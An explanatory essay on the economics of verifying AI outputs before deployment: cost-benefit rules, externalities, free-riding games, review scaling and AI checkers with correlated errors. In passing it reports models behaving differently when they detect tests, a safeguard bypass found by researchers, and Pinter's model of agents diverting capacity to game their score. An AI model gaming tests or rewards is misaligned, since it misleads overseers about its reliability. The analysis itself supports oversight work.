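# Why competing firms check AI outputs too little before deployment, and what could change it

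## What verification before deployment is, and when a single firm would pay for it

Verification before deployment means checking whether an AI system or one of its outputs is correct and safe enough for its purpose before it goes into use. This takes time, money and people who know the subject, and a firm that skips it can ship sooner and charge less. If each firm checks only as much as makes sense for it alone, the whole industry can end up checking less than its customers, the public or even the firms themselves would want.

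Both developers and deployers face the choice. A developer builds an AI model and checks it before releasing it to the public. A deployer uses a model's outputs or builds a product on the model. Deployers check smaller things more often, such as a piece of code, a report, or an action that an AI agent is about to take.

### What developers and deployers check

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the developers' methods. Model evaluations measure how well a model performs a given task, including harmful ones such as helping with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. In a staged release, the developer first releases the model to a limited group of users, which leaves more ways to respond if something goes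 wrong.

The AI company Anthropic used all of these for a model that it released in June 2026 in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an exercise on novel chemical weapons in which seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. In another trial, five teams of three people used the model to work on a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts graded the results. SecurityWeek reported that outsiders in a programme that pays for discovered flaws also spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way round the model's safeguards, and found none. When Anthropic showed an earlier model of this class to selected partners, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public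 got Fable 5, which has filters on high-risk biology and cybersecurity requests, and only vetted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer filters.

All this was expensive and still left gaps. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of those safeguards. Anthropic then suspended both versions for all users. The danger was probably small, because Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Public access returned on July 1 with a stricter filter, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

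A deployer's check could have caught the errors in a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report, which the department published in July 2025, contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist, according to Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). Anyone who had looked up the references would have found the fake ones. A university researcher, Chris Rudge, spotted the problem and alerted the media. Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, as CFO Dive reported. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on the benefits of AI that also appeared to contain numerous fabrications, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026).

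Outsiders seldom learn what checks a deployer requires. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cited a Financial Times report that Amazon, after a series of outages, had begun requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement and that only one of the incidents was related to AI.

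### The decision of a firm with no rivals

Take a firm with no competitors that must decide whether to check one output. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that the check catches an error, *L* the harm that an error does, and *c* the cost to verify, which covers the time, expertise and money that the check takes. Assume for now that correcting an error costs nothing once someone has found it. A firm that bears all the harm gains from checking when

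*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an output is wrong 5% of the time, an error does $1,000 of harm, and a check costs $30 and catches 80% of errors. Checking avoids 0.05 × 0.80 × $1,000 = $40 of harm on average. The firm pays $30 to save $40, so it checks.

Now let the firm bear only half the harm, while its customers or the public bear the rest. The same check saves the firm $20 and still costs it $30, so it does not check. The AI, the check and the size of the harm are all exactly as before. Over 1,000 outputs the sums look like this:

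| | No checking | Checking every output |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | 50 | 10 |
| Harm to everyone | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $30,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost to a firm that bears half the harm | $25,000 | $35,000 |

Not checking saves the firm $10,000 but leaves everyone together $10,000 worse off. The harm to other people is an externality, a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and that the firm does not count. In this example, the firm would check only if it had to pay for at least 75% of the harm.

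The same rule can be used to find how likely an error must be for a check to be worth its price. Suppose that a full check of the references in the Deloitte report would have cost A$2,000 (an invented figure) and caught every fake, and that the refund was the firm's only loss. The check would then have been worth buying if the chance of error was above about 2%. Counting damage to the firm's reputation would lower that threshold. A real example is Anthropic's *Code Review*, a service in which AI agents look for bugs in a proposed change to a program. According to its documentation, a review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. If there is a 5% chance of a bug and an 80% chance of catching it, the fee alone is worth paying when the bug would cost the firm more than about $375 to $625. Customers can have the service run once per change, after every revision, or only on request,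 so each decides how much checking to buy.

A deployer that handles thousands of similar outputs can estimate *p* and *q* from its records. This is much harder for a developer, because the harms it worries about most may never have happened. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in the two, which makes a test's catch rate uncertain. They add that a red team's failure to find a fault does not mean the risk is low. A developer therefore has to choose a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept, and it often does so only implicitly.

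The gap between the person who decides and the people who bear the harm can also open inside a firm. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The employee's gain from checking with effort *s* is

(1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × [(*b* + *l*) × *w* − *k*] − *v*(*s*).

Here *a* is the chance that the AI is right, and *φ*(*s*) is the chance that effort *s* catches an error. The square brackets contain the value of attempting a fix. If the redone work is right, the employee gains the benefit of a success (*b*) and avoids the loss from a failure (*l*). The sum of these is multiplied by the chance *w* that the redone work is right, and the cost *k* of redoing it is subtracted. The last term is the cost of the effort. The rule is the same as before, except that corrections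 now have a cost and may fail.

In the paper's default numbers, the AI is right 65% of the time and the employee 75%. Turning a failure into a success is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the employer, who bears only 0.3 of each unit of the employee's effort. Suppose doing the task by hand takes an employee 2.5 units of effort, and checking at full effort takes 1 unit but catches only 23% of the AI's errors. The full check is worth about 0.65 units to the employee, less than the effort it takes, and a lighter check isn't worthwhile either. The employee still does better by handing over the task unchecked than by doing it by hand. This leaves the employer 1.85 units worse off than before the AI arrived, although the full check would have gained it about 1.5 units in return for bearing 0.3 units of effort. If the employee could catch two-thirds of errors at full effort, they would choose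 to check fairly hard, and the employer would come out ahead. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show that employees can check too little simply because their stakes differ from the employer's, even if they are neither careless nor overconfident.

### How much checking is enough

Checking only some outputs can be better than checking them all. In the example of the $30 check, the 5% error rate might be the average of two equal groups of outputs, one wrong 1% of the time and the other 9%. A check would then avoid an average of $8 of harm on an output from the safer group and $72 on one from the riskier group. The firm would do best to check only the riskier group, for an average net gain of $21 across all outputs, compared with $10 if it checked every one.

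To sort outputs in this way, a firm needs some signal of which ones are likely to be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested such signals on six document tasks from financial services, using four AI models. The aim was to leave errors in no more than 1% of items after human review. When the tool gave only its answers, a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to read all of the output. When the tool also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share to be read fell to 49%, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool check its own work as well lowered the share to 44%, but took about twice as long, and the limit held in 16 set-ups. This is a small study by one researcher, partly on synthetic documents that are tidier than real ones, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The differences between tasks are more striking. The models made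 no errors when copying fixed fields out of fund documents, but got about 20% of items wrong when reconciling account balances against a list of transactions. In the $30 example, checking pays once the error rate passes 3.75%, so a firm with those stakes should check the reconciliations and could leave the copied fields unchecked.

The case for checking selectively also applies to an agent's individual actions. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that when a coding agent's own model verified every step of its work, the run cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as an unchecked run. With a small, locally run model as the checker, it cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much. Checking can recover some of this cost, because an agent that learns of a mistake early may need fewer steps to finish. But an agent that checks itself at every step would have to shorten its run by 66% to recover the full cost, and the largest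 reduction in the experiments was 19%. Checking every step is therefore worth the cost only if it prevents enough harm, though occasional checks can save nearly as much as they cost.

Unchecked output is therefore not proof of failure. The relevant measure is the verification shortfall, the gap between the checking firms settle on and the checking that would be best for everyone affected. In the two-group example, a firm that bears half the harm saves $36 by checking a riskier output, more than the $30 the check costs, so it checks the riskier half and skips the safer half. That is the best policy, so the shortfall is zero even though half the outputs go unchecked. If the same firm could not tell the groups apart, it would check nothing.

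### When a rival's choice matters

A second firm changes the calculation only if one firm's actions affect the other's earnings. Suppose two firms each bear all the harm from their own errors. Each gains $10 per output by checking, whether or not the other checks. Checking is then a dominant choice, meaning that it earns a firm the most whatever its rival does. Both firms check, which is an equilibrium because neither could gain by changing its choice alone, and in this case it is also the best outcome.

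Now suppose the firms are two consultancies, A and B, and clients who read about a fabricated report from one trust both less. An error by either firm costs each of them $500. If A checks an output, A pays $30 and saves $20 on average, and B also saves $20 on average without doing anything. B's saving is an externality too, this time a benefit. The middle column of the table shows each firm's average gain over neither checking, when each produces one output.

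| | Gain to A, gain to B | The same, with a $15 bonus if both check |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | $10, $10 | $25, $25 |
| Only A checks | −$10, $20 | −$10, $20 |
| Only B checks | $20, −$10 | $20, −$10 |
| Neither checks | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

If B checks, A earns $20 by skipping and $10 by checking. If B skips, A earns nothing by skipping and loses $10 by checking. Skipping is A's dominant strategy because A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both firms skip and earn nothing, although each would have earned $10 if both had checked.

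In the right-hand column, the only change is that the two firms' work goes into a joint report, and the client pays each firm $15 more per output if both check, because an error in either part would spoil the whole. A now earns more by checking if B checks ($25 against $20), but still earns more by skipping if B skips. A game with these incentives is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both firms check and one in which neither does, and which one results depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With these numbers, A checks only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to check.

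How to get more checking depends on which game the firms are in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A skips checking even when it is certain that B will check, so promises and good information do not help unless something also changes what the firms earn. In the stag hunt, credible news that B checks is enough to make A check. The games differ little in this example, where any bonus above $10 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt.

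## Harm that falls on others, and checks that benefit everyone

Firms can check AI outputs too little even when they don't compete for customers. Part of the harm from their errors falls on outsiders, so the firms don't count it as a cost. And when one firm pays for a check, other firms can often use what it learned without paying.

### Harm to outsiders

Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when a harm is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. One of their examples is an AI system that lets people make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the system.

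The firm with the $30 check could only check an output or skip it, so it stopped checking once outsiders bore enough of the harm. A firm that can choose how much to check will usually respond to outside harm by checking less, without stopping altogether. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a deployer that puts AI agents to work and sets a budget for verifying what they do. They write the loss from unverified work as

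*X*ₐ = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*ᵥ) × *L*ₐ.

*L*ₐ is the amount of work the agents do, and the verifiable share, *s*ᵥ, is the fraction of it that people can afford to verify. Alignment, *τ*, measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. If agents do $1,000 of work, people can afford to verify 40% of it and alignment is 0.9, the loss is 0.1 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $60.

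The deployer pays for only some of this loss. It raises its verification budget until a further increase would cost more than it would save the deployer in losses. It verifies more if it pays more for each unit of loss, and also if its agents do more work, because more is at stake. It verifies less when alignment is better. If it pays almost nothing for losses, its budget falls to the minimum.

### Checks that other firms can use

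Catalini, Hui and Wu list three by-products of verification that help other deployers: precedents, tools and shared knowledge about safety. For example, once the press had reported the invented references in the Deloitte report from the previous section, any consultancy could learn to look for the same fault without having to discover it first.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare AI models, are a more expensive example. A good one helps developers, customers and regulators, most of whom pay nothing towards it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a private producer that captures only a fraction of the value a valid benchmark creates. The producer invests until its share of the extra value equals the extra cost. If it captures a fifth, it stops when another $1 of spending would still create $5 of total value.

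Someone also has to keep paying for benchmarks, because they become less useful as models learn to solve the easier questions and as questions leak into the data used to train new models. If a firm publishes its test questions, others can train on them and the test loses its value, but publishing the procedure behind the test does much less damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) extends the argument to safety research, which has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, and calls it "essentially a public good".

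Some safety work helps only the firm that pays for it. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one developer whose language model several competing firms use in their products. When the developer makes the language model safer, all of these firms benefit, but the fees it negotiates with them return only part of the value, so it may invest too little. A client firm that does extra safety training on its own version has fewer costly accidents and can take sales from its rivals. In Tsoy's model, client firms generally spend more on this training than would maximise the industry's total profit. It covers everyday errors such as bad advice and leaves out catastrophic risks, but it suggests that free-riding is a problem mainly for checks whose results other firms can use.

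### The condition for too little checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu put outside harm and free-riding into one equation. They assume a continuum of deployers, which means so many that each is a negligible part of the whole. Each deployer chooses an amount of verification effort *v* at a private cost *κ*(*v*), and each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. All the efforts add up to a total, *V*. A higher total raises the verifiable share for everyone, including deployers that made no effort. In equilibrium every deployer chooses the same effort, which satisfies

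*κ*′(*v*) = *ϑ* × (1 − *τ*) × *L*ₐ × ∂*s*ᵥ/∂*V*.

The left-hand side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, ∂*s*ᵥ/∂*V* is how much the verifiable share rises when total effort increases a little. Multiplying it by (1 − *τ*) × *L*ₐ gives the loss that everyone together avoids. The internalised share, *ϑ*, is the fraction of that loss that a deployer counts as its own. A planner who wanted the best result for everyone would set *ϑ* to 1.

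Some invented numbers show how the equation works. Agents again do $1,000 of work with an alignment of 0.9. People can verify 30% of the work if nobody makes an effort, and each unit of total effort adds 20 percentage points. One more unit therefore avoids 0.1 × $1,000 × 0.2 = $20 of loss. Effort costs $10 × *v*², so its marginal cost is $20*v* per unit. The condition becomes 20*v* = 20*ϑ*, so effort equals *ϑ*. The continuum has a total size of one, so *V* equals *v*.

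| Internalised share *ϑ* | Effort | Verifiable share | Loss | Cost of effort | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | $50 | $10 | $60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | $60 | $2.50 | $62.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 32% | $68 | $0.10 | $68.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 30% | $70 | $0 | $70 |

As *ϑ* falls towards zero, so does effort, because a deployer will not pay to avoid a loss that it does not count. In this example, effort reaches zero only when *ϑ* does, because the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. If every unit of effort cost an extra $5, for instance to set up a test, effort would reach zero once *ϑ* fell to 0.25.

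Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the problem to grow because they think AI work is getting cheaper faster than verification is. They propose liability as a way to raise *ϑ*. They also argue that careful deployers will lose business to careless ones if buyers cannot tell their work apart.

The equation's weakness is that, in a continuum, no single deployer can change *V*. If one deployer doubles its effort, total effort and the verifiable share stay the same, so it gains nothing. Its best choice is to make no effort, even if it bears every dollar of its own losses. The equation gives a positive level of effort only because Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that each deployer counts a share *ϑ* of what would happen if everyone's effort rose. They do not derive this share from the deployers' own choices. (Esposito and Zhang's model avoids the difficulty because its single producer does change the quality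 of the benchmark.) Catalini, Hui and Wu describe this part of their paper as a sketch and leave the full treatment to a later version.

### The same argument with a countable number of firms

The conclusion also holds if we replace the continuum with *N* firms, each large enough to affect the total. Suppose each unit of checking effort is worth 8 to all the firms together, whichever firm makes it, and each firm captures 1/*N* of that value. An effort of *v* costs a firm *v*². One more unit of effort brings the firm 8/*N* and costs it 2*v*, so it stops at *v* = 4/*N*. That unit brings the group as a whole 8, so the best effort for the group is 4 per firm.

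With four firms, each chooses an effort of 1. Their 4 units of checking are worth 32 and cost 4, so total welfare is 28. If each chose 4, the 16 units would be worth 128 and cost 64, so total welfare would be 64.

Good intentions are not enough to sustain the better outcome. When all four firms choose an effort of 4, each ends up with 16. If one firm cuts its effort to 1 while the others stay at 4, it gets 25 and the other three drop to 10 each. An effort of 1 is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma like the one between the two consultancies.

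| Number of firms | Effort each firm chooses | Best effort for each firm | Welfare reached | Best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 | 64 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 31.84 | 1,600 |

A single firm has no verification shortfall, because no other firm shares the benefit. As the number of firms grows, each firm's effort shrinks towards zero, and it is exactly zero with a continuum of firms. None of the harm in this example falls on outsiders, so free-riding alone causes the shortfall. The fraction 1/*N* has the same effect as *ϑ*, but its value follows from the number of firms.

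The table assumes that a unit of checking is worth 8 in total, however many firms there are. A tool that anyone can copy might instead be worth 2 to every firm that uses it. Each firm would then still choose an effort of 1 as the industry grew, while the best effort would rise in step with the number of firms, so the shortfall grows under either assumption. The example also assumes that the tenth check is as useful as the first. If later checks found fewer new problems, a firm would have another reason to check less whenever it expected the others to check a lot.

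To bring outside harm back into the example, suppose that half of the value of each check goes to the public, so the four firms together capture only 4 of the 8. The next table shows the effort of each firm and the total welfare, including the public's. In the right-hand column, the firms choose the effort that earns them the most as a group.

| | Each firm chooses alone | The firms choose together |
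|---|---|---|
| Firms bear half the harm | Effort 0.5, welfare 15 | Effort 2, welfare 48 |
| Firms bear all the harm | Effort 1, welfare 28 | Effort 4, welfare 64 |

Making the firms pay for all the harm doubles their effort, but they still free-ride on each other. If they instead choose their effort together, the free-riding ends, but they still ignore harm to the public. The best outcome requires both changes. Choosing together helps more in this table only because there are four firms and outsiders bear half the harm.

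### When more checking raises wages

In all of these examples, everyone together gains if every firm checks a little more. Pinter (2026) argues in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* that this may not hold once checking affects wages. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, models an economy of many small firms. Each owns some AI capacity, and an AI agent decides how to use it. The agent can do useful work or use capacity for an unauthorised task that raises its score without helping the firm, which Pinter calls diversion. A coding agent might write software that passes the tests but does not do what the firm needs.

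The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the score. When it diverts some capacity, the amount *b* satisfies

*m* × (extra profit from one more unit of useful work) = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*).

The right-hand side is the gain in score from diverting a little more capacity. It depends on *ψ*, the weight of the score in the agent's objective, and it shrinks as diversion grows (*b*₀ is a constant). On the left, *m* is the fraction of profit the firm expects to keep, which is less than 1 because diversion across the economy raises the chance of a common loss, an event that destroys part of every firm's output. An owner can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that are harder to game. Verification of intensity *s* multiplies *ψ* by *e*⁻ˢ, at a cost that rises with the square of *s*.

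If one firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work and its profit rises, but the firm is too small to affect wages. If all firms verify more, they all want more people to work alongside their AI. Pinter assumes the supply of labour is fixed, so this extra demand raises wages. Useful AI work then adds less to profit, so the agents move some capacity back to chasing the score. Diversion still falls, but by less than each owner expected when deciding how much to spend on verification.

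Suppose there is no risk of a common loss. Each owner buys verification until the last dollar would just pay for itself at the old wage. But when every owner spends that dollar, wages rise, and it does not quite pay for itself. A small cut in verification by all firms would then raise welfare, so these firms check slightly too much. The loss comes from the capacity that agents divert in response to the higher wages. The wage increase itself only moves money from owners to workers.

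The risk of a common loss has the opposite effect. Each owner ignores its own agent's effect on this risk, which is an externality of the kind Catalini, Hui and Wu describe. If everyone verifies more, the common loss becomes less likely and firms expect to keep more of their profit, which also shifts the agents towards useful work. Whether more verification helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

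In Pinter's numerical example, a common loss destroys half of all income and has about a 4% chance of occurring. A small increase in verification then has a wage effect of about −0.006 and a benefit from lower risk of about +0.024, per unit of *s* and in the model's units of welfare, so more verification helps. If the chance of a common loss were about 1% and the other parameters stayed the same, the two effects would roughly cancel out. The wage effect therefore matters most when diversion does little harm outside the firm. Pinter did not estimate the risk from data, but did ask four AI models for plausible values as an exploratory step. Their central answers implied fairly low diversion, with common risk adding little to it.

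Welfare rises more reliably if firms pay for the extra verification by buying less AI capacity. In the example, a firm has about 1.2 units of capacity, of which its agent diverts 0.44. If every firm raises *s* by 0.1 and cuts its capacity by about 0.054, its total spending stays almost the same. Tighter control of the agent offsets the smaller capacity, so the amount of useful work hardly changes. Firms therefore want about as many workers as before, and wages stay the same. Nearly all of the cut comes out of diverted capacity, so the common loss becomes less likely. Welfare rises at a rate of about 0.037 per unit of *s*, roughly twice the gain from adding verification alone.

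This result applies to small shifts by all firms together, starting from the mix of capacity and verification that each owner prefers. A firm that shifts alone gains nothing, because it already has the mix it prefers. The result also requires some diversion and some common risk initially, and extra risk must not cause so much new diversion that the process escalates on its own. Pinter warns that a subsidy for verification would change firms' choices in other ways and would need its own analysis.

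The wage effect would be weaker if higher pay attracted more workers, because wages would then rise less. It may also depend on timing, since a similar wage effect on investment in AI capacity disappears when firms hire before their agents act. In this model, verification controls only a firm's own agent and produces no tools or knowledge that others can use. If other firms could reuse the hidden tests, each firm's spending would also save the others money, and Pinter's figures would understate the case for more verification.

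## Why checking falls behind as AI output grows

The examples so far used a fixed amount of AI work, but AI output is growing fast, and people read no faster than before. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI produces and what people can check to widen. If they are right, the share of AI work that someone checks can fall even if no firm becomes less careful.

### Two cost curves and four zones of work

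Catalini and colleagues rank tasks from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1). An AI can do task *i* at a cost of

*c*ₐ = *i* / *K*,

where *K* is computing power. When computing power doubles, the cost of every task halves. The cost to verify the result is

*c*ₕ = *w* × *t* / *S*.

Here *w* is the reviewer's wage, *S* is the reviewer's experience, and *t* is the time an error takes to become apparent. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, but a bad venture-capital investment can take years to fail. This delay is a cost in the model because somebody has to be responsible for the work until the outcome is clear. Experience shortens the delay, since an expert can often foresee how work will turn out, but experts charge more. If a reviewer with twice the experience earns three times the wage, the check costs 50% more.

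A firm gives a task to an AI when that costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to verify the result when the cost of checking, *c*ₕ, is below its verification budget, the most it will pay to check that task. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether each condition holds.

| | Check costs less than the budget | Check costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
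| A person is cheaper than AI | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, a proper check costs $60, and the firm will pay at most $40 for one. If an AI would cost $160, a person does the work and the task sits in the Pure Tacit Zone. Then computing power doubles, the AI's cost falls to $80, and the firm gives the task to the AI. The check still costs $60, which is more than the firm will pay, so the task moves into the Runaway Risk Zone. More computing power can only move tasks up the table. A task moves left only if checks become cheaper or the firm's budget for them rises.

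In this example nobody checked the person's work either, so switching to AI adds risk only if the AI makes more or worse errors, or if the low price leads the firm to produce much more.

Firms budget more for checking where they bear more of the harm, so Catalini and colleagues expect experts to keep checking work in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence.

Some outputs are easy to check however hard they were to produce, such as mathematical proofs, one of the paper's examples. Computers can also do some checks entirely, such as running a program against a set of tests. Catalini and colleagues count these checks as ordinary automated work, so the second curve excludes their cost. That curve stays high, but it covers only what people still have to judge. Plenty of other verification gets cheaper with computing power.

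### From full review to sampling

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will stop reviewing everything and rely on samples and automated tests, because expert reviewers are scarce and slow to train. The table shows a hypothetical firm whose reviewers can review 80 outputs a day, assuming that 5% of outputs are wrong and that a review catches every error.

| | Before | After output grows tenfold |
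|---|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Outputs reviewed | 80 | 80 |
| Share reviewed | 80% | 8% |
| Wrong outputs | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs that nobody reviews | 1 | 46 |

Output grows tenfold, but the number of errors that get through grows 46-fold. To keep that number at one a day with the same reviewers, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

The table's figures also depend on AI work taking no longer to review than human work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 conversations about proposed code changes, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If each round takes the same time, the firm's reviewers would review about 72 outputs a day, or 7% of the total.

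The number of errors reviewers catch depends on which outputs they pick. A random 80 would contain about 4 of the 50 errors. If the firm could rank its outputs by risk well enough that the riskiest 80 contained half of the errors, reviewers would catch 25. A random sample is still useful for estimating the error rate, but one day's sample gives only a rough estimate. Finding 4 errors in 80 outputs is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 12%.

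A firm could instead produce less. Catalini and colleagues propose capping AI work at the loss a firm will tolerate divided by the expected loss per dollar of work. In the previous section's example, $1,000 of work with an alignment of 0.9 and a verifiable share of 40% led to a loss of $60. If the verifiable share fell to 8%, the firm would have to cut the work to about $650 to keep the loss at $60, giving up sales that a less careful rival could take.

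None of this is needed if the 920 unreviewed outputs are all simple and low-risk, in which case reviewing 8% may be plenty.

### AI models as checkers

Firms could use AI to check outputs, since AI checks, like the work itself, get cheaper as computing power does. Suppose again that 5% of outputs are wrong. If an AI checker makes its mistakes independently of the model that did the work and misses a fifth of the errors, 1% of all outputs are wrong and get through. If the checker shares the other model's blind spots and misses 70% of the errors, 3.5% get through. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be a large problem, but they assume the size of the effect rather than measuring it.

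Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The two models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 5% and 20% and no correlation, both are wrong at once 1% of the time. A correlation of only 0.29 raises this to 3.5%, the same as in the shared-blind-spot example.

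That is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured. They had 15 models with publicly available weights judge whether claims in five datasets were true. On the false claims, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.25, which would put the example at 3.2%. The comparison is rough because the models judged ready-made claims, not each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model reviews another.

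Using a checker from a different model family made little difference to how many false claims were accepted. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their written answers, the correlation between two models' judgements was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second method of reading the activity. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a firm gains more by choosing an accurate checker than by choosing one from another company.

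A deployer can find some of these shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both models to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses shared errors when both models accept only the false claim.

Using better models to check outputs will not necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. But because they also make fewer errors, fewer can still get through when one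 better model checks another.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human code reviewers. It concedes that a model may miss the kinds of faults it tends to produce, and recommends having several agents review the code and approve it only if they all agree. Evidence on panels of models suggests that this would be expensive. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled 1,000 items and carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 29% of items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. They must have disagreed on the other 66%, which a firm that required unanimity would have to send to a person. Up to 15% of the labels that the panel agreed on would still be wrong.

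A majority vote among models avoids most of that human work but can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

There is also good evidence that AI review works. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, both since superseded, write programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. Either the same model or the other one then read each program and could rewrite it, but not run it. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the final version worked.

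| Writer and reviewer | Drafts that failed | Failures fixed | Working drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 33 | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 33 | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 10 | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 10 | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |

Claude missed 21% of the faulty Codex drafts, almost exactly the fifth in the independent-checker example. It missed 70% of its own faulty drafts, which matches the pessimistic example. But there were only ten of these, and Codex missed just as many of them, so the problems may have been hard. The last row shows that a weaker reviewer can do more harm than good by "correcting" work that was already right, a risk the arithmetic above leaves out.

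Claude wrote programs without review for about $0.23 each, and 91.4% of them passed. When Codex wrote the programs and Claude reviewed them, each cost $0.44 and slightly fewer passed. A firm with access to both models would have done better to skip the review and have Claude, the stronger model, write the programs.

Models can also find faults in their own work when asked about them directly. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this with 89 AI-written programs that had proven security flaws, asking the model that wrote each program to review it. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable and missed the rest, about a fifth. Because every program was flawed, the test could not measure how often the models would raise a false alarm.

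An AI checker that misses 70% of errors is still better than none if it is cheap and introduces no new errors, but a firm may trust it too much. Suppose an error costs $1,000, and a human check costs $20 per output and catches 80% of the errors that the AI checker missed. If the firm thinks 1% of outputs are still wrong, it expects the human check to save only $8 per output and drops it. If 3.5% are actually wrong, the check would have saved $28 per output.

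### How often deployers check

In surveys, many people say they use AI output without checking it. KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 66% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and that 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries (Desmarais, 2025, *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it*). The 66% counts people who skip checks and does not measure what share of their work goes unchecked.

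Company policy is an unreliable guide to what employees do. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. The rules probably vary a lot too. In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees reviewed 20% or less.

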